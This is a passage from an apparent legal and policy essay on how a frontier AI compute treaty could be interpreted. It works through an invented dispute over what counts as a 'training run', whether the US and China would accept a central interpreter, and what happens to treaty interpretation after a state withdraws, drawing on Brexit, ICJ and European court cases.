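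Using models to infer a hidden term would probably work less well on a frontier AI treaty than on contracts. The models did best when the hidden term was commercially normal, and their accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when the parties had chosen something unusual. About two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about how deals work. Their training data includes a great many contracts but no frontier AI treaty in force. And if A and B left "training run" vague because they disagreed, the models would have no hidden agreement to recover.

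Models did worse in other tests from 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found, using an automated grader, that only 53.2 per cent of the legal rules that models cited were correct. The others were the wrong rule or did not exist. An agent with the treaty's full text would make fewer such mistakes about the treaty, but it could still invent a ruling or an example of state practice.

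The answer can also depend on the choice of model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a better deal and compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended a breach, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. If A and B could each choose their own model, each could pick one that favours its own reading.

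Asking several models would not necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with each other far more than the human graders did, but even the best model only weakly matched the humans' ranking. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may present one reading of a contested term as fact and leave out competing readings. The panel could sensibly use models to search records or to write the best case for each side, but it should not count their agreement as a vote.

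### The invented case, day by day

A short clause could set the deadlines, the interim rule and the force of the answer:

The Panel would give a provisional reading within 7 days of receiving a question, and an answer within 30 days. Until the provisional reading, every party would have to hold affected training runs to the strictest reading that any party's court or regulator has applied in a decided case. The provisional reading would then apply until the Panel answers. The answer would bind every party, though the parties could replace it by unanimous written agreement, which would not affect a case already before a court. If the Panel missed a deadline, the reading then in force would continue to apply, but for no more than 60 days.

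Suppose that when A's regulator steps in, the developer has finished generating its data, using 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and has used 2 × 10²³ of the 6 × 10²³ FLOP it planned for updating the new model. It is training on 1,000 H100s. On A's reading, the developer has 10²³ FLOP left.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The judge refers the question and pauses the case. She narrows the regulator's order, so the developer can train until it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP on A's count. The panel notifies every party, and B's regulator applies the same limit to similar runs. |
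| 3 | The developer reaches the limit after about 56 hours, saves the model and pauses. |
| 7 | The panel gives a provisional reading that data generation counts, because an unnecessary pause would be easier to undo than an illegal run. |
| 14 | A, B, the developer and any other government submit their arguments. |
| 17 | The panel's engineers report that they could separate data generation from other work in a test on a public model. |
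| 21 | The panel holds a hearing. |
| 30 | By five votes to two, the panel answers that "training run" includes generating unpublished data for that run with a separate model. It publishes the vote but not the names, to protect members from their governments. |
| 31 | The judge resumes the case. B proposes an override, but A refuses, so the answer stands. |
| 45 | The judge finds from the developer's logs that all the data belonged to this run. She upholds the limit. The developer may keep the model it saved on day 3 but may not train it further. |

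Without the interim rule, the developer would have finished the run around day 10, before anyone had submitted an argument. If the panel had instead decided that data generation didn't count, the developer could have resumed on day 31 and finished a week later. It would have lost about four weeks and, if the chips had sat idle, roughly half a million dollars.

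## Would the major AI powers accept a central interpreter?

The panel's answer on day 30 would settle the dispute only if the United States and China had agreed to follow it. Their record makes that unlikely for any question that either government sees as a national security issue, though both have accepted binding rulings on trade. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't yet exist even for their draft, which involves no outside court.

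### The case for accepting one

A government that wants a frontier AI treaty has good reason to want an interpreter for it, because negotiators can't foresee every technical question. Without an interpreter, each government will fill the gaps in its own favour and expect the others to do the same.

Neutral interpretation also makes promises more believable. Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to give up its largest training runs. It has to consider that a later American administration might interpret "training run" in a way that lets American developers carry on. If a panel will decide what the words mean, the American promise is worth more to Beijing, and Washington can ask for more in return.

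Small disputes also get worse if they are left unresolved. A disagreement between two regulators over how to count 32-bit operations starts as a technical matter, but after a year of unanswered letters it looks like evidence of cheating. Leaders may also find it easier to accept a panel's ruling against them than to concede the point to a rival.

### The case for refusing

Interpreters can enlarge the obligations that governments agreed to. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of doing this before stopping it from working. A government that accepted a panel's ruling on data generation would not know how far the panel might go on the next question.

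A mistaken ruling on security is also harder to accept than one on trade, because no later ruling can undo a finished training run. Defence ministries will ask why outsiders should take that risk on their behalf.

Finally, a power that loses a dispute may leave the treaty. The treaty would be worth little without the United States or China, so the panel's members might start to favour whichever power seemed more willing to leave. The panel would then lose the neutrality that justified it.

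Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a related problem with letting a council of experts decide when to relax a compute limit. The experts might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently than governments do, and governments that expect this may refuse to sign. Finke suggests that the council could judge narrower questions instead. He also assumes that governments will guard their sovereignty less closely if they think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. States that feared nuclear war accepted international inspectors, which they had never done before.

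### Do independent tribunals work?

Two pairs of American scholars debated in the *California Law Review* how independent international judges should be. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) claim that a tribunal works best when the governments in a dispute control its judges. They argue that such a tribunal can give both governments fairly neutral information about the facts and the law, but that the governments will obey a ruling only if it suits them better than continued conflict. Judges whom the two sides appoint for one dispute have a reason to find such a ruling, because otherwise nobody will use them again. Judges with fixed terms and automatic jurisdiction are freer to follow moral ideals or the interests of other states.

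Posner and Yoo's main evidence comes from the International Court of Justice. States complied in 12 of 14 cases that both sides had agreed to bring, in 9 of 15 that arose under a treaty's dispute clause, and in 4 of 10 in which the Court relied on a general consent given in advance. The numbers are small, and another 53 disputes have no coded result. They also acknowledge that states may agree to submit only the easy cases.

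They also point to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, whose judges the two governments helped choose. It awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. But American winners collected from an account that held Iranian money, so they didn't have to rely on Iran to pay voluntarily.

The two European courts and the WTO pose a problem for this theory, because all three are independent and have fairly high rates of compliance. Posner and Yoo exclude the European courts because, they argue, Europe is a political community and the rest of the world isn't. They discount the WTO because it did not do clearly better than GATT, the older trade system, in which a losing government could block a ruling. Governments fully complied with 73 per cent of adverse WTO rulings between 1995 and 2000, compared with 54 per cent under GATT between 1980 and 1994, but the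 difference was not statistically significant.

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that this removes the three tribunals that did best on both independence and effectiveness. They list 15 more tribunals that Posner and Yoo left out, 13 of which have permanent judges and compulsory jurisdiction. By one count, international tribunals had heard 18,277 cases by 2002, 14,946 of them in the last 13 years of that period. Governments would probably not keep creating independent tribunals, and using them more, if those tribunals served them badly.

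Helfer and Slaughter attribute the growth to credibility. An independent tribunal makes it more likely that other states will notice a violation and call it one, which exposes the violator to sanctions and damages its reputation. A tribunal can't do this if everyone expects it to defer to the parties. They think independence helps most when a treaty demands big changes in behaviour or protects something that many states share. For example, if two states fish the same migrating stock, judges who must please both may ignore everyone else who depends on it. Similarly, judges who had to please only Washington and Beijing might approve a loose reading of the training limit that suited both and endangered other countries.

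This is the better theory of what an AI treaty needs, but the evidence doesn't show that a great power would accept it. All 15 of the extra tribunals are regional, and two European courts supplied roughly half of the recent cases. Helfer and Slaughter concede that only 64 of the UN's 191 members had accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Posner and Yoo cite a more encouraging study of trade disputes from 1973 to 1998 by the economist Chad Bown. He found that a ruling was more likely to open a market when the complaining country bought a large share of the other's exports and could therefore retaliate. The United States and China can hurt each other, so each would have some reason to obey a ruling in the other's favour.

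Helfer and Slaughter also argue that governments can limit independent judges through appointments and other controls, an approach they call "constrained independence". *Competition and Control* (Opinio Juris, 2008) expresses doubt that the existing controls were enough. In *Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Dunoff and Pollack, who interviewed judges at leading international courts, argue that a court can fully have at most two of three things: independence, accountability through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. An AI panel that published its vote without names would give up transparency, but its members could seek reappointment without fearing punishment for a particular vote.

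### The United States

American governments have treated trade rulings and security rulings very differently. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ended his tariffs on imported steel after the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them. In 2018 the United States imposed new steel tariffs, citing national security. A WTO panel rejected that justification in December 2022 in a case brought by China. The United States replied that it would not let WTO panels decide questions about its essential security, and it kept the tariffs.

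Nicaragua had a similar experience after it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 over attacks on its ports and support for rebels. The United States withdrew from the Court's general jurisdiction in 1985 and ignored the 1986 judgment against it.

American courts may not be able to apply an international ruling even when the president wants to obey it. Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican, for murder in 1993 without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. A court sentenced him to death. In 2004 the ICJ held that he and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. A week after the president's instruction, his government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had let Mexico sue.

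In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. The justices agreed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States under international law, but held that it wasn't domestic law. A treaty obligation becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute or if the treaty is *self-executing*, meaning that its makers intended it to apply directly in national courts. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future political action. The president could not turn that promise into law by himself, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

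Harrison, in *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence*, takes a similar view of tribunals in general, arguing that their decisions have no automatic effect in American law, even when the United States has joined the agreement that set up the tribunal.

If the judge in country A were American, the panel's answer would therefore bind the United States, but she might not have to apply it. The treaty could say explicitly that national courts must apply the panel's answers, and the Senate could approve it on that basis. A statute would be safer, and Congress has already passed one for trade cases with Canada and Mexico. It lets panels from two countries review decisions on import duties in place of American judges. Those panels apply American law, so following them is a smaller concession than following a foreign reading of a treaty. The Supreme Court also noted that a later statute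 overrides an earlier treaty within the United States, so Congress could reject an answer it disliked, although the country would still be in breach of the treaty.

Other parties would need similar laws. Medellín's lawyers could not name a single country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as automatically binding.

### China

China generally prefers consultation to adjudication. In 1972 the government in Beijing disowned the previous Chinese government's acceptance of the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and it has never accepted that jurisdiction itself. It usually opts out of ICJ dispute clauses in the treaties it joins, as it did with the Genocide Convention. The United States in effect opted out of that convention's clause too, by requiring its own consent to each case.

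The South China Sea dispute shows how China behaves when a tribunal hears a case over its objections. China had joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2006 it used the convention's opt-out for disputes over sea boundaries and military activities. The Philippines sued in 2013 and framed its claims to avoid those subjects. China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries. The arbitrators disagreed, and in July 2016 they unanimously held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China declared the award null and void and still does not recognise it.

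China also attacked the choice of arbitrators. It had declined to appoint one, so the Japanese president of the law of the sea tribunal filled four of the five seats. An AI treaty that let an outside official fill empty seats would keep the panel working, but a government that stayed away could cite those appointments as a reason to reject the result.

China would probably ask for an AI treaty to exclude military projects, and after the 2016 South China Sea ruling it would not want the panel to decide which projects the exclusion covered. It might demand a *self-judging clause*, which lets the state concerned decide for itself whether an exception applies. The United States took much the same position when it defended its steel tariffs at the World Trade Organization.

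But China has accepted some tribunals. It accepted compulsory dispute settlement when it joined the WTO in 2001, has changed a number of its rules after losing cases, and belongs to the group that arbitrates appeals while the Appellate Body has no members. It also stayed in the Convention on the Law of the Sea after 2016, so it has accepted, at least on paper, the convention's binding references to the Seabed Disputes Chamber for its deep-sea mining contracts.

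In 2025 China led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. Mediators can propose a settlement, but each government can refuse it.

### When a national court rejects the answer

Even if a government accepts a central interpreter, its national judges may not follow it. This has happened even in the European Union, where governments have shared a court for decades. In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the European Central Bank could lawfully buy government bonds under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). The Court of Justice said it could, but on 5 May 2020 the German judges rejected that answer by seven votes to one. They called its reasoning incomprehensible because it had not seriously examined whether the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aim. They held that both the Court of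 Justice and the bank had exceeded the powers Germany had given the EU.

The judges gave the European Central Bank three months to explain why the programme was proportionate, or Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened a case against Germany in 2021 and closed it that December after the government promised to respect the authority of the Court of Justice. Officials settled the dispute, but the German court never withdrew its judgment.

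Poland's conflict went deeper because it concerned the independence of judges. In July 2021 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Poland need not obey interim orders from the Court of Justice about the organisation of its courts. In October, in a case brought by the prime minister, it held that parts of the EU's basic treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution. That month the Court of Justice fined Poland a million euros a day for ignoring one of those interim orders, and the Commission later deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

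The Court of Justice gave its fullest response on 18 December 2025, when it found that the Tribunal's two rulings had violated EU law and that a country can't use its constitution to escape the Court's interpretations. It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and lawfully established court, because of irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. By then Poland had a new government, which had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings.

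The EU could withhold money, and neither country wanted to leave. An AI treaty would have no comparable budget, and a national court that rejected the panel's answer might have its government's full support. The German case also suggests that the panel could take a simple precaution by giving full reasons and addressing the strongest argument against its reading, so that national judges have less excuse to reject it.

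### What both governments have said about AI

The Trump administration has repeatedly opposed international control of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026. The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against them, although the panel can only publish assessments.

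President Trump has been more open to verification for biological weapons. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on them with an AI verification system. That proposal would not, however, let anyone check American AI.

China sounds much more favourable to international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that gives the UN a central role. But the plan also stresses respect for national sovereignty, and neither proposal includes a binding limit on Chinese developers or a tribunal that could rule against Beijing. The dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026 doesn't include one either.

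These statements are mostly about worldwide governance, so they don't rule out a narrow treaty between the two powers. Governments have also reversed their positions on arms control when they became frightened enough. But neither government has so far said anything to suggest that it would let outsiders interpret a limit on its own training runs.

### The designs, from least to most demanding

The table ranks six designs by how much control a great power would give up. The precedents come from other fields, mainly trade.

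| Design | Has Washington accepted one? | Has Beijing accepted one? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission that needs both sides' agreement | Yes, in the ABM Treaty and the 2020 trade deal with China | Yes, in the same trade deal |
| Ministers who try to agree on an answer for a national court | Yes, in NAFTA and the USMCA | No known treaty |
| Independent body that gives advisory opinions | Yes, the ICJ at the request of UN bodies | Yes, the same |
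| Panel that both governments help appoint, with binding rulings | Yes, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Yes, in trade agreements such as the one with New Zealand |
| Standing tribunal that binds states | Yes, the WTO's Appellate Body, which it later blocked | Yes, the same body |
| Standing tribunal that gives binding answers to questions referred from other cases | No | Yes, but only for seabed mining contracts |

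The 2020 trade deal is the most relevant precedent for the first row, because the United States and China negotiated it with each other. Neither government had to accept a neutral judge, even on subjects such as soybeans and patents. Officials handled complaints in stages, up to the American trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they still disagreed, the complaining government could take proportionate measures on its own. If the other government thought those measures were in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement.

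Article 158 of Hong Kong's Basic Law requires Hong Kong courts to refer some questions of interpretation to China's own legislature, so it is not a precedent for China obeying an outside body.

The panel proposed for the invented case belongs in the last row. It would be easier to accept because the two powers would have a say in appointments and the parties could override an answer, but it would still require more of Washington and Beijing than either has accepted in a security treaty. They might agree to it for a short list of counting rules, such as how to convert 32-bit operations, where neither side knows in advance which reading will favour it. Data generation would be harder to include once one country's developers depended on it. There, the two governments would be more likely to accept a joint commission that could ask the panel for an advisory opinion if its members deadlocked.

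## What happens to access to interpretation when a state withdraws?

A state that dislikes how a court interprets a treaty can often leave the treaty. Leaving ends its future obligations, but disputes about what it did as a member can continue, and someone still has to interpret the treaty to resolve them. British courts can still refer questions on some subjects to the EU's Court of Justice years after Brexit, but Venezuelan courts lost access to the Andean Tribunal on the day their government gave notice of withdrawal.

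### The default rule

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention sets the default rules, which apply unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. A state no longer has to perform the treaty from the day its withdrawal takes effect. But withdrawal "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before that day. The state must still comply during the *notice period*, the time between announcing its withdrawal and leaving.

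Suppose country B gives six months' notice on 1 January and leaves the treaty on 1 July. In March, one of its developers completes the disputed run. If generating data counts as training, the March run exceeded the treaty's limit, and B still owes country A a remedy for allowing it. The same run in August would not put B in breach, because B would already have left the treaty.

Article 70 does not give A a forum in which to prove any of this. B consented to be sued only through the treaty's dispute clause, and after July it can argue that the clause lapsed for B along with the rest of the treaty. A could reply that the right to sue over past breaches is one of the rights that survive. The wording might support that reading, but a court could also decide that A had no such right until it filed a case. A's judge could still refer a question to the treaty's panel, since A remains a party, but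 B would have no duty to accept the answer.

A needs *continuing jurisdiction*, a central body's power to rule on a former party's obligations after that party has left. The agreement on Britain's departure from the EU contains several versions of this power.

### The last ordinary references from Britain

The United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020, but most EU law continued to apply there during a transition period that ended on 31 December. British courts could refer questions to the Court of Justice throughout the transition. The withdrawal agreement also let the Court answer any question they had referred by the last day, and made its answer binding in Britain.

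A tribunal in Northern Ireland sent one of the last of these questions in December 2020. According to Courthouse News, the authorities had refused universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, to a woman with Dutch and Croatian nationality. The Court of Justice gave a binding answer in July 2021, more than six months after British courts had lost the general right to ask. It allowed the refusal in principle, but the authorities first had to check that the woman and her children could live in dignity without the money.

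Courts in the remaining EU states can still ask the Court of Justice about Britain's time as a member. *Monthly Case Law Digest May 2026* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises one such case, *Crédit agricole*. In 2013 a bank employee sued in France for sex discrimination under a contract governed by British law. By the time the case reached France's highest civil court, Britain had left the EU, and the judges asked whether they still had to interpret the British rules in line with an EU directive on equal treatment. The Court of Justice held that they did, because nothing in the EU treaties or the withdrawal agreement ended the directive's effect on a dispute that was already pending. This is close to what would be expected under Article 70, but the employee got an answer only because she had sued in a country that was still a member.

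A British judge hearing a new case about, for example, consumer law copied from an EU directive can no longer refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Parliament kept much of the old EU law as domestic law. British courts generally still follow the Court of Justice's rulings from before the end of 2020, although higher courts may depart from them. British courts may consider later rulings but do not have to follow them.

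### Eight more years for citizens' rights

Part Two of the withdrawal agreement let EU citizens settled in Britain and Britons settled in the EU keep many of their rights. The EU wanted its Court to keep interpreting those rights, while the British government wanted to end the Court's role. They compromised by letting the Court keep a role for a limited period.

Under Article 158 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), a British court may refer a question about Part Two if the case began within eight years of the end of the transition, which means by 31 December 2028. Because the limit applies to when the case began, a lawsuit filed in December 2028 could spend two years in the lower courts and still lead to a reference in 2031. For disputes over applications for residence status, the eight years started when the agreement entered into force on 1 February 2020,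 so they end in early 2028.

The Court of Justice's answer has the same force in Britain as an ordinary preliminary ruling has in a member state. Britain no longer has a judge on the Court, but it can take part in these cases as a member state would. However, under Article 158 a British court "may" refer a question but doesn't have to. The UK Supreme Court can therefore decide a difficult question about citizens' rights itself, whereas a court of last instance in a member state usually must refer it.

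The government also had to change its own legislation. The UK Parliament's *Dispute resolution and enforcement after Brexit* pointed out that the planned references conflicted with clause 6 of the Brexit bill then before the House of Lords. Even if a treaty allows judges to refer questions, a judge will probably obey a national law that forbids it.

British courts took four and a half years to use Article 158. The High Court made the reference in *BZ, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025) on 16 July 2025, and the Independent Monitoring Authority's *Case Referred To The Court Of Justice For The European Union* (2025) describes it as the first, as far as that authority knows. The claimant, a woman from Bangladesh, had come to Birmingham in December 2021 to live with her son, a Spanish citizen who supported her financially. She says he locked her in the house and sometimes left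 her without food for days. After she escaped in January 2023, the authorities refused her universal credit because her right to live in Britain had come from depending on her son, and she no longer depended on him.

The withdrawal agreement protects some family members who stop being dependent, but the judge could not tell whether this covers someone who was still abroad when the transition ended. Neither side had made much of the point, but he asked them to address it. The government opposed a reference because it had not accepted that the woman was dependent on her son at the relevant date, and if she wasn't, the court didn't need the answer. The judge first collected evidence on her dependency. The government then conceded that she had been dependent, and he sent the question. The monitoring authority, set up under the withdrawal agreement to protect EU citizens in Britain, had suggested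 changes to the question's wording.

Other judges have declined to make a reference. In *BHO, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Health* (2026), the High Court considered hospital charges for people who had applied late for residence status. The Solicitors Journal's *BHO v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that the judge relied on EU case law to reject some of the government's justifications, but dismissed the claim and refused a reference because she found the answer clear. According to LexisNexis' *UKSC in Simkova* (2026), the Supreme Court also made no reference in *Simkova* (2025), where it held that EU nationals in Britain cannot claim the child element of universal credit for children who live in an EU country.

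Three cases are too few to show whether British judges are avoiding the EU's Court of Justice. Much of the law on residence and benefits was settled before Brexit, so the judges may have fewer questions to refer. They still read the court's rulings and apply its test for when a reference is unnecessary.

When the window closes, British courts will no longer be able to refer questions about citizens' rights to the Court of Justice, but courts in the EU will. In 2035, a court in Lyon will still be able to ask about a British pensioner's rights, because the withdrawal agreement is part of EU law. A court in Leeds applying the same article to a Polish pensioner will have to decide alone, and the agreement will require it only to have "due regard" to the Court of Justice's rulings since 2020.

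### Northern Ireland, and a question nobody could refer

Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on goods so that trucks can cross the border with Ireland without customs checks. The normal reference procedure still applies to those rules. The UK Supreme Court's *Practice Direction 11* lists the provisions the procedure covers and says that the court will refer a question about them unless one of the usual exceptions applies, such as when the answer is obvious. The same is true of questions about certain EU budget rules.

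The Northern Ireland procedure has no fixed end date, but the Northern Ireland Assembly votes at intervals on whether the trade rules should continue. In December 2024 it kept them for another four years. If it ever votes against them, the rules and references about them lapse two years later.

The list leaves out Article 2 of the same arrangements, now called the Windsor Framework. In Article 2, Britain promised that Brexit would not reduce certain rights set out in the Belfast Agreement, the 1998 peace agreement. The omission mattered in *Dillon*, which the Supreme Court decided on 7 May 2026.

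Martina Dillon's husband was shot dead in 1997. A 2023 British law offered conditional immunity to people involved in killings during the Northern Ireland conflict. According to the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon*, the courts in Northern Ireland refused to apply the immunity provisions because they breached Article 2, and the case was the first appeal against such a decision. The Northern Ireland courts relied on an EU directive that lets victims of crime challenge a decision not to prosecute.

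The Supreme Court reversed them on this point. The withdrawal agreement lets people rely on a provision in court only if it has *direct effect* under EU law. Under *Demirel*, a 1987 ruling of the Court of Justice, a provision of an agreement between the EU and another country has direct effect if it contains a clear and precise obligation that needs no further measure to implement it. The judges applied this test and found the parts of the Belfast Agreement that the families cited too general to meet it.

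Murray (2026), in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland's Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*, accuses the judges of using the test to get the result ministers wanted. He argues that *Demirel* should apply to the directive but not to the Belfast Agreement, because the Agreement is not with the EU. He also cites a 2020 British government paper that listed the victims' directive among the rights that Article 2 protected. The court said that a government's later statements can help to show what a treaty means but cannot give a provision direct effect. Murray answers that only Britain owes this obligation, so what Britain said about it should count. The government paper had been online for nearly six years, and officials removed it the day after the judgment.

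Others were pleased. The legal scholar Richard Ekins thought the Northern Irish rulings had exposed Acts of Parliament to a veto by the courts, and he welcomed the end of much of that risk.

Murray has a good point about the 2020 paper, because it gave the families a very plain statement of what Britain thought it had promised. His charge about the judges' motives is harder to support. Either way, the Supreme Court applied a European test to a kind of text that the European judges had not written it for, and it had no procedure for asking them whether it had done so correctly. Britain's exit left the right in place, as Article 70 would suggest, but ended access to the European judges who usually interpreted it.

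### When arbitrators have to ask

The families in *Dillon* have no further way to reach the Court of Justice, but the EU does. If it thinks Britain has broken the withdrawal agreement, it can raise the matter in a joint committee and, if talks fail, take Britain to arbitration. When the dispute raises a question about the meaning of EU law, the arbitrators must refer it to the Court and follow the answer.

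Solicitors Journal's *Dillon judgment and Withdrawal Agreement tensions* explains how this would divide the case. The Court of Justice would decide what the victims' directive covers and how direct effect works. The arbitrators would interpret the Belfast Agreement, decide how much weight to give the 2020 paper, and rule on whether Britain was in breach. The article predicts that the European Commission will come under pressure to act. But the Commission may have other things to negotiate with Britain, and Martina Dillon cannot start an arbitration herself.

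Writing about a 2018 draft of the agreement, Peers called the Court's role in arbitration unavoidable for the EU, because under the Court's own case law only the Court may give EU institutions a binding interpretation of EU law. Britain has since agreed to repeat the arrangement. In March 2026 the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told Parliament (*European Court of Justice*, 2026) that planned deals on food and farm products, emissions trading and electricity would give the Court a limited role in helping an independent tribunal with questions of EU law. Although its predecessors had campaigned to escape the Court, the government was willing to accept references from arbitrators, provided that the Court didn't decide who won.

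### A reference about the exit clause itself

In 2018, while Britain was still a member, a Scottish court used a preliminary reference to find out what the EU's exit clause, Article 50 of the EU Treaty, meant. Article 50 lets a member state withdraw by notifying the European Council, where the heads of government meet. Membership ends two years later unless a withdrawal agreement takes effect on another date or the governments agree on more time. The article doesn't cover what happens if the state changes its mind.

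A group of British, Scottish and European parliamentarians, including Andy Wightman, went to court in Edinburgh in December 2017 to ask whether Britain could cancel its notice of withdrawal from the EU without the other countries' permission. The first judge refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. He thought it was hypothetical because the government did not intend to cancel, according to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union*. The appeal judges disagreed and referred the question on 3 October 2018, because members of Parliament would soon vote on a withdrawal agreement and needed to know whether staying in the EU was a real alternative.

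The British government asked the Court of Justice not to answer whether a state could cancel its notice of withdrawal. The European Commission and the Council of the EU argued that it could, but only if the European Council agreed unanimously. The Court rejected both positions and held that a state may cancel alone, because otherwise the other members could force it out against its will. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *UK can reverse article 50 notice, EU court rules*, the decision to cancel must follow a democratic process, and the state must communicate it to the European Council in writing, unequivocally and unconditionally. The state can cancel until a withdrawal agreement enters into force or, if there is none, until the two-year period and any extension run out.

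The Court delivered this judgment on 10 December, 68 days after the reference, faster than the average urgent case in 2025. *The ECJ Confirms that Article 50 Notification can be Unilaterally Revoked* (Garner, 2018) calls the speed extraordinary. The question was unusually easy to handle quickly because it involved a single article and no disputed facts.

Britain never cancelled its notice, so the *Wightman* ruling changed the options Parliament could consider but not its decision. Everybody did, however, know the legal position before the vote. By contrast, no court has ruled on whether North Korea properly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Wightman* was possible because Article 50 has a long notice period, during which British courts could still refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. If notice had ended membership at once, the court in Edinburgh would no longer have been a member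 state's court and could not have asked the question.

### A case filed on the second-last day

Colombia gave notice on 27 November 2012 that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty in which Latin American states agreed to let the International Court of Justice decide their disputes. Eight days earlier, the Court had awarded Nicaragua a large area of the Caribbean that Colombia also claimed. Under the Pact, a state that gives notice remains a party for one year. On 26 November 2013, one day before that year ended, Nicaragua sued again and accused Colombia of violating Nicaragua's rights in those waters.

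Colombia and Nicaragua disagreed about the Pact's exit clause. Its first paragraph keeps the Pact in force for a year after notice, and its second provides that notice has no effect on cases begun before it. Colombia inferred that notice has an immediate effect on cases begun afterwards. It argued that if the drafters had wanted to protect cases filed during the year, they could have copied the clear wording of other treaties. Nicaragua relied on the first paragraph, arguing that if the Pact stays in force for the year, its clause on going to court should too.

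In *Alleged Violations of Sovereign Rights and Maritime Spaces in the Caribbean Sea* (2016), the International Court of Justice sided with Nicaragua because Colombia's reading would have ended nearly all the Pact's procedures on the day of the notice, leaving little in force for the rest of the one-year notice period. The Court also held that, since Nicaragua had filed in time, it could still decide the case after the Pact ceased to bind Colombia.

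In April 2022, more than eight years after Colombia's exit, the Court found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights. It also held, by ten votes to five, that it could rule on incidents at sea that took place after the Pact had ended between the two countries, because they were similar to and connected with the earlier ones. A state sued during its notice period may therefore have to answer for some of what it does after it leaves. In the invented example, A would be wise to sue B before 1 July.

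### Russia and Venezuela

The European Convention on Human Rights allows new cases against a state even after it has left. Under Article 58, a departing state remains responsible for anything it did before its exit took effect, and the same rule applies to a state that loses its membership of the Council of Europe. The Council expelled Russia on 16 March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The European Court of Human Rights (2022) decided that Russia would remain a party to the Convention for six more months, until 16 September, and that the Court could hear complaints about events up to that day.

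Russia disagrees about the date it stopped being a party. Irish Legal News' *Russia officially no longer party to ECHR* (2022) reports Russia's position that it left shortly before the expulsion, with immediate effect. If that were right, the Court would have no jurisdiction over Russia's actions during six months of the war.

By September 2022, 17,450 applications were pending against Russia, and it had not fully carried out 2,129 earlier judgments and settlements, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). In June, Russian deputies had passed a law that let the government ignore any judgment made after 15 March, according to Agence Europe's *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). Russia also lost its seat on the Court. The Court has continued without Russia's cooperation, and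 in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, among many other violations.

Of the exits described here, this one formally leaves the most access to interpretation. The victims get an authoritative finding, and other states can use it when they consider sanctions or claims for compensation. But Russia was complying poorly before it left, and a court's continuing jurisdiction gives a former party no new reason to obey.

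Venezuela's exit from the Andean Community was much more abrupt. President Hugo Chávez's government denounced the founding agreement on 22 April 2006 to protest trade deals that Colombia and Peru had negotiated with the United States. The agreement has no notice period, and a departing country's rights and duties end immediately, except for certain trade preferences, which last another five years. Leaving it also means leaving the treaty that created the Andean Tribunal, so Venezuelan courts immediately lost the right to refer questions to the Tribunal.

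They had hardly ever used that right. The trade mark agency continued to apply the Andean rules until September 2008, when it went back to a Venezuelan law from 1955. For more than two years after the withdrawal, Venezuelan officials were therefore deciding cases under a shared text, while the one body that could interpret it for all the members was no longer accountable to Venezuela and no longer interpreted it for Venezuela. The five years of trade preferences had a similar gap, since the exit clause named nobody to interpret them.

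### Leaving the court but staying in the treaty

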